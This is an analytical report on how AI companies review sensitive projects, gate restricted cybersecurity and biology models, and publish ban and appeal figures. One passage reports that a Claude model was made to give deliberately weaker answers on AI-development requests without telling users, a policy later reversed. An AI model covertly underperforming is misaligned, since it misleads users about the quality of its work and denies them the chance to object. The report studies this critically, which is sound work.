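The Reuters account is valuable because it includes dates, votes and commercial motives that companies tend to leave out of their own reports. But it depends on executives who chose to speak and may have preferred to discuss decisions that reflected well on their companies. Rights activists told Reuters that companies should not make such decisions alone and that internal committees could not be truly independent.

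### What changed at Google in 2025

Until February 2025, Google's principles included a list of four applications it would not pursue, two of which concerned weapons and surveillance. Google then removed the list, as SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. It replaced the list with promises of human oversight, due diligence and ways of gathering feedback.

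Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) says Google's old policy ruled out AI whose primary purpose was surveillance. The policy's wording was narrower, ruling out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", so Google's reviewers had to decide whether a given project violated them. The weapons entry covered technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people or directly help to injure them.

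In 2022 Google was testing a procedure for reviewing projects that raised surveillance concerns. Reviewers looked first at the end use, then at whether the user was a government, a company or an individual, and finally at possible safeguards. They used the procedure to review Dynamic World, a dataset that tracks land use from satellite images, and concluded that its social benefit outweighed the possible harm. Some such projects could therefore pass even under the old principles.

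Refusals before and after February 2025 are hard to compare because Google removed the list. Suppose ten customers a year ask for help with weapons. Under the old rule, sales staff might have turned all ten away without opening a case, and Google would have counted no refusals. If reviewers now consider all ten and decline six, the count rises from zero to six, even though Google now accepts four projects it would once have rejected. If Google had recorded the earlier ten as declined cases, the count would fall from ten to six. To compare the two periods, readers would need to know how many requests Google rejected under a fixed rule.

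### What Google reports about launch reviews

Google changed what it reported at about the same time. Its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes requirements that models and applications must meet before release. For instance, an application that generates sound or video must include a reliable way to mark its output as AI-made. Executives then examine the test results, safeguards and remaining risks before deciding whether to launch.

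Google's latest *Progress Report* (2026) gives more detail on who makes these decisions. A forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves the release of models. Risk experts review applications centrally, and some applications go to forums for their particular kind. A separate council of senior managers and board members advises on the long-term risks of AI with broadly human abilities, but Google does not say that it decides individual cases.

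The 2026 report does not give the number of launches that these bodies reviewed, changed, delayed or stopped. It also gives no example of a refusal and does not describe how Google reviews custom deals with customers. Its longest account of a single release covers Gemini 3, which Google judged safe enough to deploy.

The closest figure to a total number of reviews is a count of tests. In 2025, one of Google's teams completed more than 350 exercises in which staff tried to make the company's AI systems produce harmful material. That count can't be used to calculate how often Google refuses to release a product, because the same product may go through several exercises, and each exercise produces a list of weaknesses rather than a decision about release.

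The move to launch reviews may partly explain why Google stopped publishing counts. In 2023 it was already merging its AI reviews into its company-wide risk management procedures. If the AI reviews are no longer a separate step, Google may not have a total to compare with the 500 reviews of 2023. It could still publish how many launches its forums considered and how many they refused.

Even that number would exclude some decisions, because a launch review happens only once a team has something to launch. Google Cloud's committees could reject a customer's idea before anyone had built it. The lending project, for example, would not have reached a launch forum.

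### What IBM has disclosed about its reviews

IBM (2023) says its AI Ethics Board makes the results of its reviews available to all employees. Staff can also consult guidance based on earlier cases and a list of AI uses that need the board's approval, according to Security Intelligence, an IBM website. IBM evidently has a record that people outside the board can use, though it would have to protect its clients' identities before publishing any of it.

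IBM (2024) reports in an account of the board's first five years that each business unit has employees called AI Ethics Focal Points. They look for possible problems, reduce the risks of individual projects and forward cases to the board when necessary. IBM now calls the board its Responsible Technology Board.

Under this arrangement, any refusal rate that IBM published would depend on which stages of review it covered. If the business units settled 90 of 100 cases without refusing any, and the board refused two of the remaining ten, the rate would be 20 per cent for the board but 2 per cent for the whole process. Microsoft's and Google's hardest cases also go to senior panels, so a fair comparison would have to start counting cases at the same stage of review for each company.

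| Company | Recent account | What it contains on cases and refusals | Refusals named | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | February 2026 | Description of launch reviews, with no number of cases or refusals | None in 2026; face recognition, credit scoring and Imagen among those named earlier | Unfair bias, misuse and unsettled policy questions |
| Microsoft | 2026 | More than 450 submissions in the year to June 2026, with no number of refusals | None in 2026; face recognition on police cameras, named in 2023 | Technical difficulty and a lack of legislation |
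| IBM | November 2024 | Description of how business units refer cases to the board | Face recognition to detect fevers and face coverings, named in an interview in 2021 | Manual checks would intrude less on privacy |

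## What do companies publish about access they refuse or withdraw?

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic give no totals for applications or refusals in their guides for restricted-access applicants, although applications should be easier to count than sensitive-use reviews because every case starts with a form. Anthropic publishes half-yearly figures on account bans and appeals, but these cover customers who already had access.

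### Microsoft's application forms

Microsoft put face recognition under its Limited Access scheme in June 2022. At the same time, it announced it would stop selling software that infers a person's emotions, gender or age from their face, as Fortune reported. Customers can still use Microsoft's software without applying if they only want to detect whether a picture contains a face, but they need approval to identify the person or to check whether two pictures show the same person.

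The scheme also covers synthetic voices, talking avatars, speaker recognition, and celebrity recognition in pictures and video. Customers must submit a separate form for each service, so one company could account for several applications.

Some people who want a service are never formally refused. Microsoft directs customers whose intended use is not on its list to a feedback form and treats their request as a suggestion for the future. A small theatre that wanted to recreate a retired actor's voice could submit the registration form, but it would be ineligible without a Microsoft account team, and Microsoft does not accept requests to be assigned one. Microsoft does not explain whether it records such a form as declined.

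Microsoft gave customers who already used its face recognition a year to apply. One of them was Uber, which used it to check that the driver matched the account. Microsoft announced that from 30 June 2023 it would cut off those whose applications it had not approved. That would include customers who never applied, so the number who lost access could be much larger than the number refused. Microsoft also asked customers it had already approved for synthetic voices to apply again, so a count of approvals would include some of them twice.

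Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* requires approved customers to provide "meaningful human oversight" and to put strong technical limits on the system's inputs and outputs. Microsoft decides at its "sole discretion" who gets access to face recognition. Its guidance on the scheme gives no number of applicants, approvals or refusals for any service and does not describe a way to appeal.

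### OpenAI's programmes for cybersecurity and biology

OpenAI screened customers when it first offered access to GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Developers joined a waiting list and could release products built on the model only after OpenAI had reviewed them. OpenAI ended the waiting list in November 2021. Its current programmes apply to particular kinds of work where a stronger or less restricted model could help attackers as well as legitimate users.

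One of these, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and gives people who defend computer systems wider use of OpenAI's models. According to TestingCatalog, individuals apply through ChatGPT and companies go through OpenAI's sales staff. The two routes could produce different records, because refusing an individual probably leaves a rejected form, whereas a salesperson might discourage a company before it applies.

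In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had joined, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Nearly half were banks or investment firms. OpenAI also gave American and British government institutes access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, its cybersecurity model, for testing. The 17 names are not a full count of members, because OpenAI presented them as examples. The announcement also does not give the number of applicants, so readers cannot work out what share of them joined.

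One of several routes for biologists is OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a form for organisations that want to use its mainline models. The applicant must have a verifiable identity and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. The organisation must also name someone to watch for misuse by its staff, and must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI may suspend access without a refund.

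OpenAI has a separate scheme for selected institutions that have service agreements with it. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. These researchers have lost some use of the models before applying for anything, so a count of refused applications would not include them.

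The strongest biology models are in the GPT-Rosalind family, which has two levels of access, Discovery and Research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that Discovery covers everyday work, such as analysing data and planning experiments, while Research covers frontier work and includes the newest model. A laboratory with Discovery access needs a further review to get Research access. OpenAI decides which level an organisation qualifies for, so if a laboratory wanted Research and got Discovery, the decision could count as an approval or a partial refusal.

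After approval, an owner or administrator of the organisation must still accept the terms and the price, and authorise OpenAI to activate the model. A laboratory that gives up at this point because of the cost is counted among the approvals but not among the users.

OpenAI tells unsuccessful applicants to follow the instructions in their decision notice and to contact its support staff if the next step is unclear. Its guides to GPT-Rosalind and to biology access contain no figures on applications, approvals or refusals, and neither describes a formal appeal.

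### Anthropic's cybersecurity and biology programmes

The safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Security professionals can apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks:

- Defense Access is for work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that attack computer systems with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Up to 75 people in an organisation can use it.
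- Specialized Access is for testing critical systems, such as power grids and the software that flies aircraft. It has a limit of 25 people.

Higher tiers require stronger evidence. A small testing firm that lacks recognised accreditation can still apply for Red Team Access if its business registration is at least a year old, it publishes information about its services, at least two of its testers hold suitable certificates, and it can show recent work for a client. A capable firm that opened six months ago would fail the registration requirement, so its refusal would not be evidence that it was dangerous.

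Membership covers an organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use the models in work for customers needs separate approval for each service or product, so a firm with four services might send Anthropic five applications.

Anthropic's guide gives no counts of applications, approvals or refusals. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but Red Team reviews are taking longer "because of high demand", which is the guide's closest indication of how many people apply.

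#### Reasons and appeals

Anthropic revised the guide several times in 2026, and the changes affect what an applicant can learn from a refusal. An October version listed the factors behind Anthropic's decisions, including the nature of the applicant's work, the difficulty of confirming who it was, and the chance that someone could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The current version does not include the list of factors.

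An older version of Anthropic's guide, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, had an appeal form and said the company expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". The current guide invites unsuccessful applicants to reapply, preferably with stronger evidence. This makes mistakes harder to count. A successful appeal would show that Anthropic had reversed a refusal, but a successful second application looks like any other approval, and the applicant may have succeeded only because its evidence had improved.

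The change in how Anthropic assigns tiers would also affect the figures. In the October version, applicants filled in one form and Anthropic placed them in the highest tier they qualified for. Applicants now choose a tier, and those who don't qualify for a higher tier may get a lower one while Anthropic reviews the rest of their application. Suppose 100 organisations want Red Team Access, but 40 of them qualify only for Defense Access. Anthropic could report 100 approvals under the old system and 40 refusals under the new one, although the same organisations would end up with the same access.

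#### Numbers admitted

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave access to its powerful Mythos model to organisations responsible for critical software. Anthropic said the project began with about 50 partners in April 2026 and added about 150 in June, but these figures don't show how many organisations it turned away. Quartz reported that Anthropic declined to name the new partners, though the data management company Rubrik identified itself as one.

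The biology programme is smaller or at least newer. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it had enrolled its "first participants", without giving a number. In the same announcement it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but biologists and chemists who took one would still have to use weaker models for professional research. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* adds that Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations. A foreign laboratory might therefore have lacked access because of its location, however good its application.

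Outsiders can identify some approved companies from announcements. In May, AppSec Santa (2026) listed three companies that had joined the Cyber Verification Program, with dates, and called the first group of members "still tiny". Lagonsin (2026), in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*, reported that ArmorCode, a security company, joined in August. A security company can use its acceptance as a credential, but it has little reason to announce a rejection. A list compiled from announcements can therefore establish a minimum number of approvals, but it can't be used to estimate the refusal rate.

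| Programme | Who can apply or take part | What the company has published about numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Limited Access | Customers with a Microsoft account team | None in the applicants' guidance |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals and companies | 17 members named as examples in April 2026 |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with business agreements, and laboratories at US universities | None in the applicants' guide |
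| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Organisations responsible for critical software | About 50 partners, then about 150 more |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Organisations, and individuals for the lowest tier | None in the applicants' guide |
| Anthropic, biology programme | Life science professionals | "First participants", without a number |

### Requests that go to a weaker model

A company can also refuse part of a service. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it openly redirected flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less powerful model. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 still answered requests about developing advanced AI models, but that Anthropic deliberately made those answers less useful and did not tell the user.

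Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. If traffic means requests, that is 300 in every million. The estimate does not show how many people the limits affected or how many of them were doing harmless work. Those people also could not have complained about a particular answer, because they did not know which answers Anthropic had weakened.

Anthropic reversed the policy within days, after the criticism described in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In a statement on 11 June, it admitted, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison, 2026). In a post reproduced by WinBuzzer (2026), it promised that flagged requests about developing advanced AI would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8", an older model, as those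 about cybersecurity and biology already did.

The decision made the restriction visible but did not remove it. Willison welcomed the change and argued that Anthropic should drop the whole category of refusals.

*Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, a German technology blogger's account (van de Meer, 2026), shows what users are now told. It reproduces a notice that interrupted a programming session in September. The notice gave the category as "cyber", named the model that would answer instead, and warned that the safeguards sometimes flag work unrelated to cybersecurity. Van de Meer notes that the filters also examine files and search results that the model reads, so a user can trigger them without typing anything suspicious. He went through the application process for the Cyber Verification Program the same day.

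Anthropic has published only relative figures on how these interruptions changed. With Fable 5.1, it expected its cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60 per cent less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. That could mean a fall from 5 interventions per 100 sessions to 2, or from 50 to 20.

Anthropic made the filters more precise, but some of the fall came from permitting more work. It began to let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards had blocked. Anthropic's figure for biology was narrower, covering only harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, on which the filters fired 85 per cent less often. It still sent research and development in the life sciences to its weaker models.

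### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic published its first figures on banned accounts in February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and its latest figures run to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The company gives the numbers of bans, appeals and successful appeals, and the percentages in this table are calculated from them.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate | Reversals as a share of bans |
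|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the latest period, bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Banned users were therefore about as likely to appeal as before, but their appeals were about three times as likely to succeed.

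Anthropic publishes the figures without explaining why the overturn rate rose. It may have banned more accounts by mistake, perhaps because one faulty filter caught many innocent users. Its staff may also have examined appeals more carefully, or become more willing to give people a second chance. Readers therefore cannot tell from the rate alone whether the original decisions got worse or the handling of appeals got better.

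The stated grounds for bans had changed earlier. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with its models. By January, Anthropic (2026) had added violations of its consumer and commercial terms and of its policy on supported regions. A person could therefore lose an account because of their location, even if all their requests were harmless. Anthropic may have banned people on these grounds all along and only improved its description, but readers can't assume that the figures before and after the change cover the same violations.

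The wider grounds alone do not explain the jump in the overturn rate. Anthropic had already listed them when it published its figures for late 2025, when only 3.3 per cent of appeals succeeded. A sudden increase in bans for location or breaches of contract in 2026 might explain it, but Anthropic does not break down the total by reason.

The totals also count accounts rather than people. In writing about Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes competitors who use thousands of fake accounts to extract its models' abilities. Closing 5,000 accounts run by one such group would add 5,000 to the number of bans, even though only one organisation had lost access. Anthropic also warns and suspends users but gives no separate figures for either.

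### How many of the bans were mistakes?

The figures for early 2026 give two very different estimates. The lower one comes from dividing the reversed bans by all bans:

42,000 ÷ 11,400,000 = 0.37%

The higher one assumes that the bans nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that users did appeal. The overturn rate then applies to every ban:

42,000 ÷ 398,000 = 10.6%

11,400,000 × 10.6% = about 1.2 million

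The lower estimate in effect counts every unappealed ban as correct. More than 11 million bans were never appealed, but some of the banned users may have missed the appeal form, found it easier to open another account or switched to a competitor. Anthropic's staff may also have wrongly rejected some appeals. But they may have forgiven some users who had broken the rules, so some of the 42,000 reversed bans may have been correct.

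The higher estimate is probably too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Someone running thousands of fake accounts would presumably replace them rather than appeal. If unappealed bans were wrong only a tenth as often as appealed ones, about 116,000 unappealed bans would be mistakes. Adding the 42,000 reversals gives 158,000, or 1.4 per cent of all bans. Anthropic has not published anything that shows whether a tenth is the right fraction.

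A ban and its appeal can also fall in different reporting periods. A user banned in late June might appeal in July and receive a decision in August, so the appeal and its result would appear in the next period's figures. This matters most when the number of bans is rising quickly. If Anthropic imposed many of the 11.4 million bans near the end of June, the share that users eventually appealed could be well above 3.5 per cent.

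None of these estimates measures how well Anthropic judges applications for its restricted models. An applicant who doesn't get Red Team Access keeps an ordinary account, and a member who later loses that tier may keep one too. Neither has been banned, so they wouldn't normally appear in the table.

### What other enforcement figures count

Anthropic also reports suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation. Its figures rose from 421 in late 2024 to 613, then 5,005, then 15,079 in the first half of 2026. Part of that rise may come from better detection. In August 2025 Anthropic described a system that compared uploaded files with known illegal images, and by January 2026 it was also using software that could recognise new ones.

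Anthropic also switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports at the start of 2026. One report could cover several images, so the last two figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic's three categories for 2026 add up to 14,825, which is 254 less than its total, and it does not explain the difference.

Anthropic's figures on legal requests count demands by governments and police for information about users. If a hospital applied for a restricted biology model and Anthropic refused, the refusal would not add to the number of bans, child-safety reports or legal requests, because none of those figures counts reviews of proposed uses.

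When Anthropic (2025) launched its Transparency Hub, the part of its website that carries these figures, it promised to keep expanding its reporting as practices developed. It has since added a report under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on how online services handle illegal and harmful content. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers certain features of the Claude.ai website from May to December 2025.

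The European report mainly concerns content moderation. This includes Anthropic's automatic detection of violations and the harmful web addresses that its search provider blocks. A blocked address could appear in the report without anyone losing an account. A ban on a business in Brazil that builds software with Claude would count towards Anthropic's half-yearly total but would not appear in the European report. The two reports cover overlapping but different periods, so adding their figures would count some actions twice and leave others out.

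Anthropic also says that the European Commission's reporting templates do not always suit a service like Claude.ai. It completed them where they applied and as far as was "reasonably practicable". The templates are useful because different companies answer the same questions, but those questions are about moderating content, not about whether a company should accept a customer's project.

In its reports on malicious use, OpenAI counts networks rather than individual accounts. A network is a group of accounts that work together, for instance to spread propaganda or run a fraud. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Because a network may contain a handful of accounts or a great many, comparing this figure with Anthropic's millions of banned accounts can't show which company enforces its rules more strictly.

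## What do the reports leave out, and for what reasons?

Readers can tell from the published counts roughly how many sensitive projects companies review. They can't judge how strict the reviews are without also knowing which projects the companies should have reviewed, what the reviewers decided and what happened afterwards. Companies have good reasons to withhold some of this information, but those reasons apply much less to totals than to names and details.

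### What readers need besides a count

Eight kinds of information would make a count of reviews easier to interpret:

- The number of eligible cases, meaning every project that met the company's criteria, whether or not anyone submitted it. If submissions fall from 500 to 300, the company may have taken on fewer risky projects, or its staff may have become worse at reporting them.
- The outcomes. A total of 500 reviews could include no refusals or 200.
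- The reasons. A company that declines a face recognition project because the software makes too many mistakes may change its mind when the software improves, but one that objects to the surveillance probably won't.
- The conditions. "Approved with conditions" could mean that a radiologist must sign every draft, or that the team must add a sentence to the user guide.
- Compliance after approval. Suppose a company approves 200 projects with conditions, inspects 20 of them and finds 5 breaches. Five breaches among 200 projects looks like 2.5 per cent, but the rate among inspected projects was 25 per cent. Readers would also need to know whether the company picked those 20 at random or because it was suspicious.
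- Exceptions. A company may ban a use and then let an executive waive the ban for an important customer. The project would look like an ordinary approval, or would be missing from the figures if the waiver spared it a review.
- Reversals, in both directions. A company can later allow what it once refused, as Google did with Imagen, or cancel an approval. Successful appeals may be a sign that reviewers are too strict, which does harm of its own. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) warns that scrupulous enforcement can keep researchers out and limit beneficial uses. The figures that Anthropic publishes on overturned bans show that a company can count reversals.
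- The customer's sector, and whether the customer is a government. A company that declined 10 of 100 projects for private firms and none of 400 for governments would have an overall refusal rate of 2 per cent. Government projects deserve their own line because people can rarely choose a different police force or border agency.

### Three companies with the same refusal rate

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each decide 500 cases in a year and decline 10 of them. All three have a refusal rate of 2 per cent, but they work very differently. Alder's advisers talk to project teams early, and 300 bad proposals are dropped before review. Birch reviews every eligible project and approves nearly all. Cedar's staff send only the easy cases to review, and 1,500 harder ones go ahead unreviewed.

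| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible projects | 800 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Dropped before review | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Went ahead without review | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Reviewed and decided | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Declined | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Refusal rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Share of eligible projects stopped | 39% | 2% | 0.5% |

To tell them apart, readers also need to know how many eligible projects never reached review and what happened to those projects. The number of eligible projects alone would not be enough, because readers who knew only that Alder had reviewed 500 of 800 might think it had let the other 300 go ahead without review.

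Alder and Cedar would both struggle to produce this figure. Alder's advisers would have to record every conversation that ended in someone abandoning an idea, and they would still miss employees who never raised an idea because they knew the rules. Cedar doesn't know which cases it missed, so it would have to compare its case log with a list of all its AI projects. Microsoft has inventories of its AI models and services, and its revised internal rules require teams to identify the uses that need extra checks. A company could estimate the total from records like these.

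The figure also doesn't show whether Birch is lenient, because its customers may bring it sensible projects. If Birch attached conditions to 350 of its 490 approvals, its reviewers were evidently finding problems, but if it attached them to only five, someone would have to read a sample of the approved cases to find out whether the reviewers had missed problems.

Small changes from year to year also mean little when there are so few refusals. Three more would raise the refusal rate at any of these companies from 2 to 2.6 per cent.

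### How companies' choices affect the figures

A company that writes its own report decides what counts as a case, when the year starts, how to group the cases and which ones to describe. Microsoft has changed what it counts, the period it covers and the categories it uses between reports, and every project it described in its annual reports ended in a release.

Truthful figures can give different impressions depending on what a company counts. Suppose a company refuses nine uses of face recognition that one police force wanted, and one project from each of three other customers. It can report 12 refusals if it wants to look strict, or four affected customers if it wants to look easy to work with. Either figure is much more useful if the company committed to that unit before seeing the results.

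Companies also choose whether to take part in outside assessments. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, large AI models that many products can use. In 2025, 30 per cent of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent in 2024 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft was among those that declined. Of the companies that did not take part, one said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy.

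For the Index, researchers used public sources to compile reports on six important companies that did not submit their own. They compared these companies with those that had volunteered reports on six items that any outsider could check, such as whether a company publishes a log of changes to its model. The volunteers scored 4.6 out of 6 on average and the others 3.5. With only 13 companies, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the volunteers were more open to begin with. Companies that publish figures on their reviews may be similarly unrepresentative of the industry.

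Publishing a number can also change how staff behave. Microsoft presents its 450 reviews as part of "increasing rigor and efficiency". If managers saw a higher total as better, staff might submit routine projects to raise it. Adding 250 harmless projects to Alder's 500 cases would cut its refusal rate from 2 to 1.3 per cent without changing any decision on the original 500.

A target for the refusal rate would create bad incentives whether it was high or low. With a low target, sales staff could persuade customers to withdraw before the decision, and with a high target, reviewers would have a reason to refuse projects they could have fixed.

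Speed targets, such as Anthropic's two days for its lowest cybersecurity tier, have similar dangers. A hurried reviewer could reject an application because a document was missing instead of asking for the document. The applicant could reapply a week later, but the company would have met its target and recorded a refusal that had nothing to do with safety.

### The case for secrecy

Most of the reasons companies have given for secrecy concern other information, such as training data and computing power. Anthropic withheld information on 27 of the Index's 100 indicators because it considered the information proprietary. Google was more specific, arguing, for instance, that figures on computing power could help competitors and attackers if combined with other details. These arguments don't apply directly to a count of refusals, because it would not help anyone build a model, but reviews raise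 other problems.

The most obvious reason for secrecy is to protect customers. A bank that asks for help with a lending system may reveal an unannounced product, and a police force may reveal an investigation. Customers who feared that a refusal would become public might go to a supplier that asked fewer questions. Leaving out a customer's name doesn't always protect it, because the request itself can identify the customer. For example, most readers could guess who had asked to scan faces at a country's only international airport.

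Grouping cases into broad sectors solves much of this problem, although small numbers need extra care. Suppose a company declines 20 projects, of which 11 are in health, 7 in finance and 2 in policing. If it reports the policing figure as "fewer than five", readers can still work it out by subtracting 11 and 7 from 20. To prevent this, the company would also have to make the total or another sector's figure less precise.

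A company can describe an individual case by removing identifying details or by waiting until the customer has announced its product. Microsoft could explain why it turned down a California police department without revealing which one, because the state has hundreds. Confidentiality is therefore a good reason to hide names and some details, but not the total number of refusals.

Legal privilege is harder to deal with. Lawyers often take part in reviews, and American law protects confidential communications in which a company seeks legal advice. A company that publishes the advice can lose that protection, sometimes for related documents too. A published refusal might also help someone who later sues the company. If the company declined one lending system because of possible discrimination and then sold a similar one, a rejected borrower could argue that it had known about the danger. Wan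 and colleagues similarly say that companies may hesitate to report the risks of AI models for fear of lawsuits.

However, attorney-client privilege generally covers what people said to their lawyers, not the underlying facts. The statement "we declined ten projects" contains no legal advice, and someone outside the legal department could write a short summary of each decision. Reporting refusals in broad categories would make it harder to connect one with a later product, but the company could still be sued. A court might order the company to hand over its unprotected records even if it had published nothing, but a borrower who had never heard of the refusal might not have sued. Companies therefore have a real, if unflattering, reason to keep quiet about individual cases.

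The security argument for leaving information out is strongest for the names of approved customers and for technical details. A list of every organisation with access to a restricted cybersecurity model would help thieves decide whom to attack. An account of why a product failed its review might describe an unfixed weakness, though the company could publish the account after fixing it.

Companies can round figures on access to avoid revealing exact numbers. Of the 13 companies in the Index, only Amazon and IBM disclosed how many users had specialised access to their models, broken down into academia, industry, non-profits and governments. They gave the numbers to one significant figure, so 340 users would appear as 300. This rounding leaves single-digit numbers unchanged, but a range such as "1 to 9" would hide them.

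The Index also offers some evidence of how much companies need to keep secret for security. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason to withhold other information. Wan and colleagues believe that companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security. If so, companies could probably also publish the number of applications they refused without much danger.

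Companies might also worry about teaching dishonest applicants how to get approved. If a company revealed that it had refused most applicants because their businesses were too new, a criminal could buy an older business. Publishing figures frequently would increase the risk, since someone who sent 50 fake applications in March could look for their effect in that month's total. Annual figures with broad reasons, such as "could not confirm identity", would reveal much less.

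Companies already publish information that would help an impostor more than the number of refusals would, such as Anthropic's rule on how long a small security-testing firm must have been registered. The worry about helping impostors is also weaker for many sensitive-use reviews, where the applicant is a hospital or police force with no need to hide its identity.

Perhaps the best reason to keep the full case log private is that privacy helps reviewers be candid. They should feel free to write that a product could get somebody killed, or that an executive is pushing too hard for approval. If they expected their comments to be published, they might write less and settle more by phone. The log would then be less useful to the company and to any later auditor.

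A summary written after the decision avoids most of this damage, because it can give the outcome and the main reason without revealing who argued for what. Google's executives, for example, could disclose the unanimous vote against the lending project without publishing the discussion. Even with a summary, reviewers who knew that the reason would become public might record "technical limitations" when the real reason was that they did not trust the customer.

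Companies may also stay silent because the first to publish its refusals would attract criticism that its competitors escaped, though they are less likely to state this reason. Customers might complain that it refused too many projects, and campaigners that it refused too few. In the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an article about the Hiroshima scheme for voluntary disclosures, several participants said that people should celebrate even a modest report rather than penalise it. Publishing ranges or delaying publication would not help much, because the critics would object to the number itself. It would help more if several companies published their figures at the same time and in the same format.

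### What outside assessments have measured

Outside assessors could encourage companies to adopt a common format by scoring them on what they publish about their reviews. So far, these assessors have focused on other kinds of disclosure.

The latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in December 2025, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. They then settled their differences and gave the companies a chance to respond. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. But the researchers had changed which companies they scored and kept only nine indicators unchanged, so the fall does not mean that companies became that much more secretive.

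Several of the 100 indicators relate to reviews. They cover statistics on how a company enforces its acceptable use policy, whether some body reviews important issues before a model's release, whether the company offers specialised access, and what its five largest government contracts are. None covers how many projects or applications the company reviewed, or how those cases ended. The 2025 edition also dropped earlier indicators on how companies justify enforcement decisions and handle appeals, so it covers reversals less well than previous editions did.

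A company can therefore score well in the Index without disclosing its refusals. Anthropic was the only company to earn every available point on acceptable use policy, but its guides for applicants to restricted models do not include the number it rejects. IBM scored 95 overall, the highest in the Index's history, and its account of its review board does not include the number of refusals either.

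Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) also covers 13 organisations, nine of which are in the Index. Unlike the Index, it includes Microsoft. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose founders include Microsoft, Amazon, Google and IBM, so it was assessing some of its own founders. Its researchers read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to judge how much progress the organisations had made on four practices:

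- sharing information about how people use their models
- sharing research on the models' effects on society
- reporting incidents and violations of their policies
- sharing feedback from users

According to *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026), the researchers divided these practices into 19 processes. All four practices apply after a model is released, so they don't cover projects that a company stops before release.

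Partnership on AI rated leading organisations' progress on incidents and policy violations, the practice closest to refusals, as moderate and other organisations' progress as limited. Its summary is inconsistent on usage information, describing the other organisations' progress as limited in one table and moderate in another. It also found that companies report child sexual abuse material, but that nobody outside them knows how common other kinds of misuse are.

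Partnership on AI's guide *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* suggests that companies publish usage by sector, location and purpose. A company that followed this advice could use the same sectors to report its refusals. Readers could then see, for example, whether the company refused an unusually large share of health projects.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, examined all 24 submissions to the Hiroshima scheme in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. Organisations use the scheme, backed by the G7 group of large economies, to describe their own procedures. The researchers also collected 110 survey responses, most often from other researchers, and interviewed people who had designed the scheme or worked for AI companies and civil society groups. They aimed to evaluate the scheme and did not score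 companies on review outcomes or anything else.

The submissions ranged from 9 pages to Microsoft's 60, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues. Most answers were general and hard to verify, and few contained numbers. Most organisations also did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do, so a review procedure they described may not have been in use yet.

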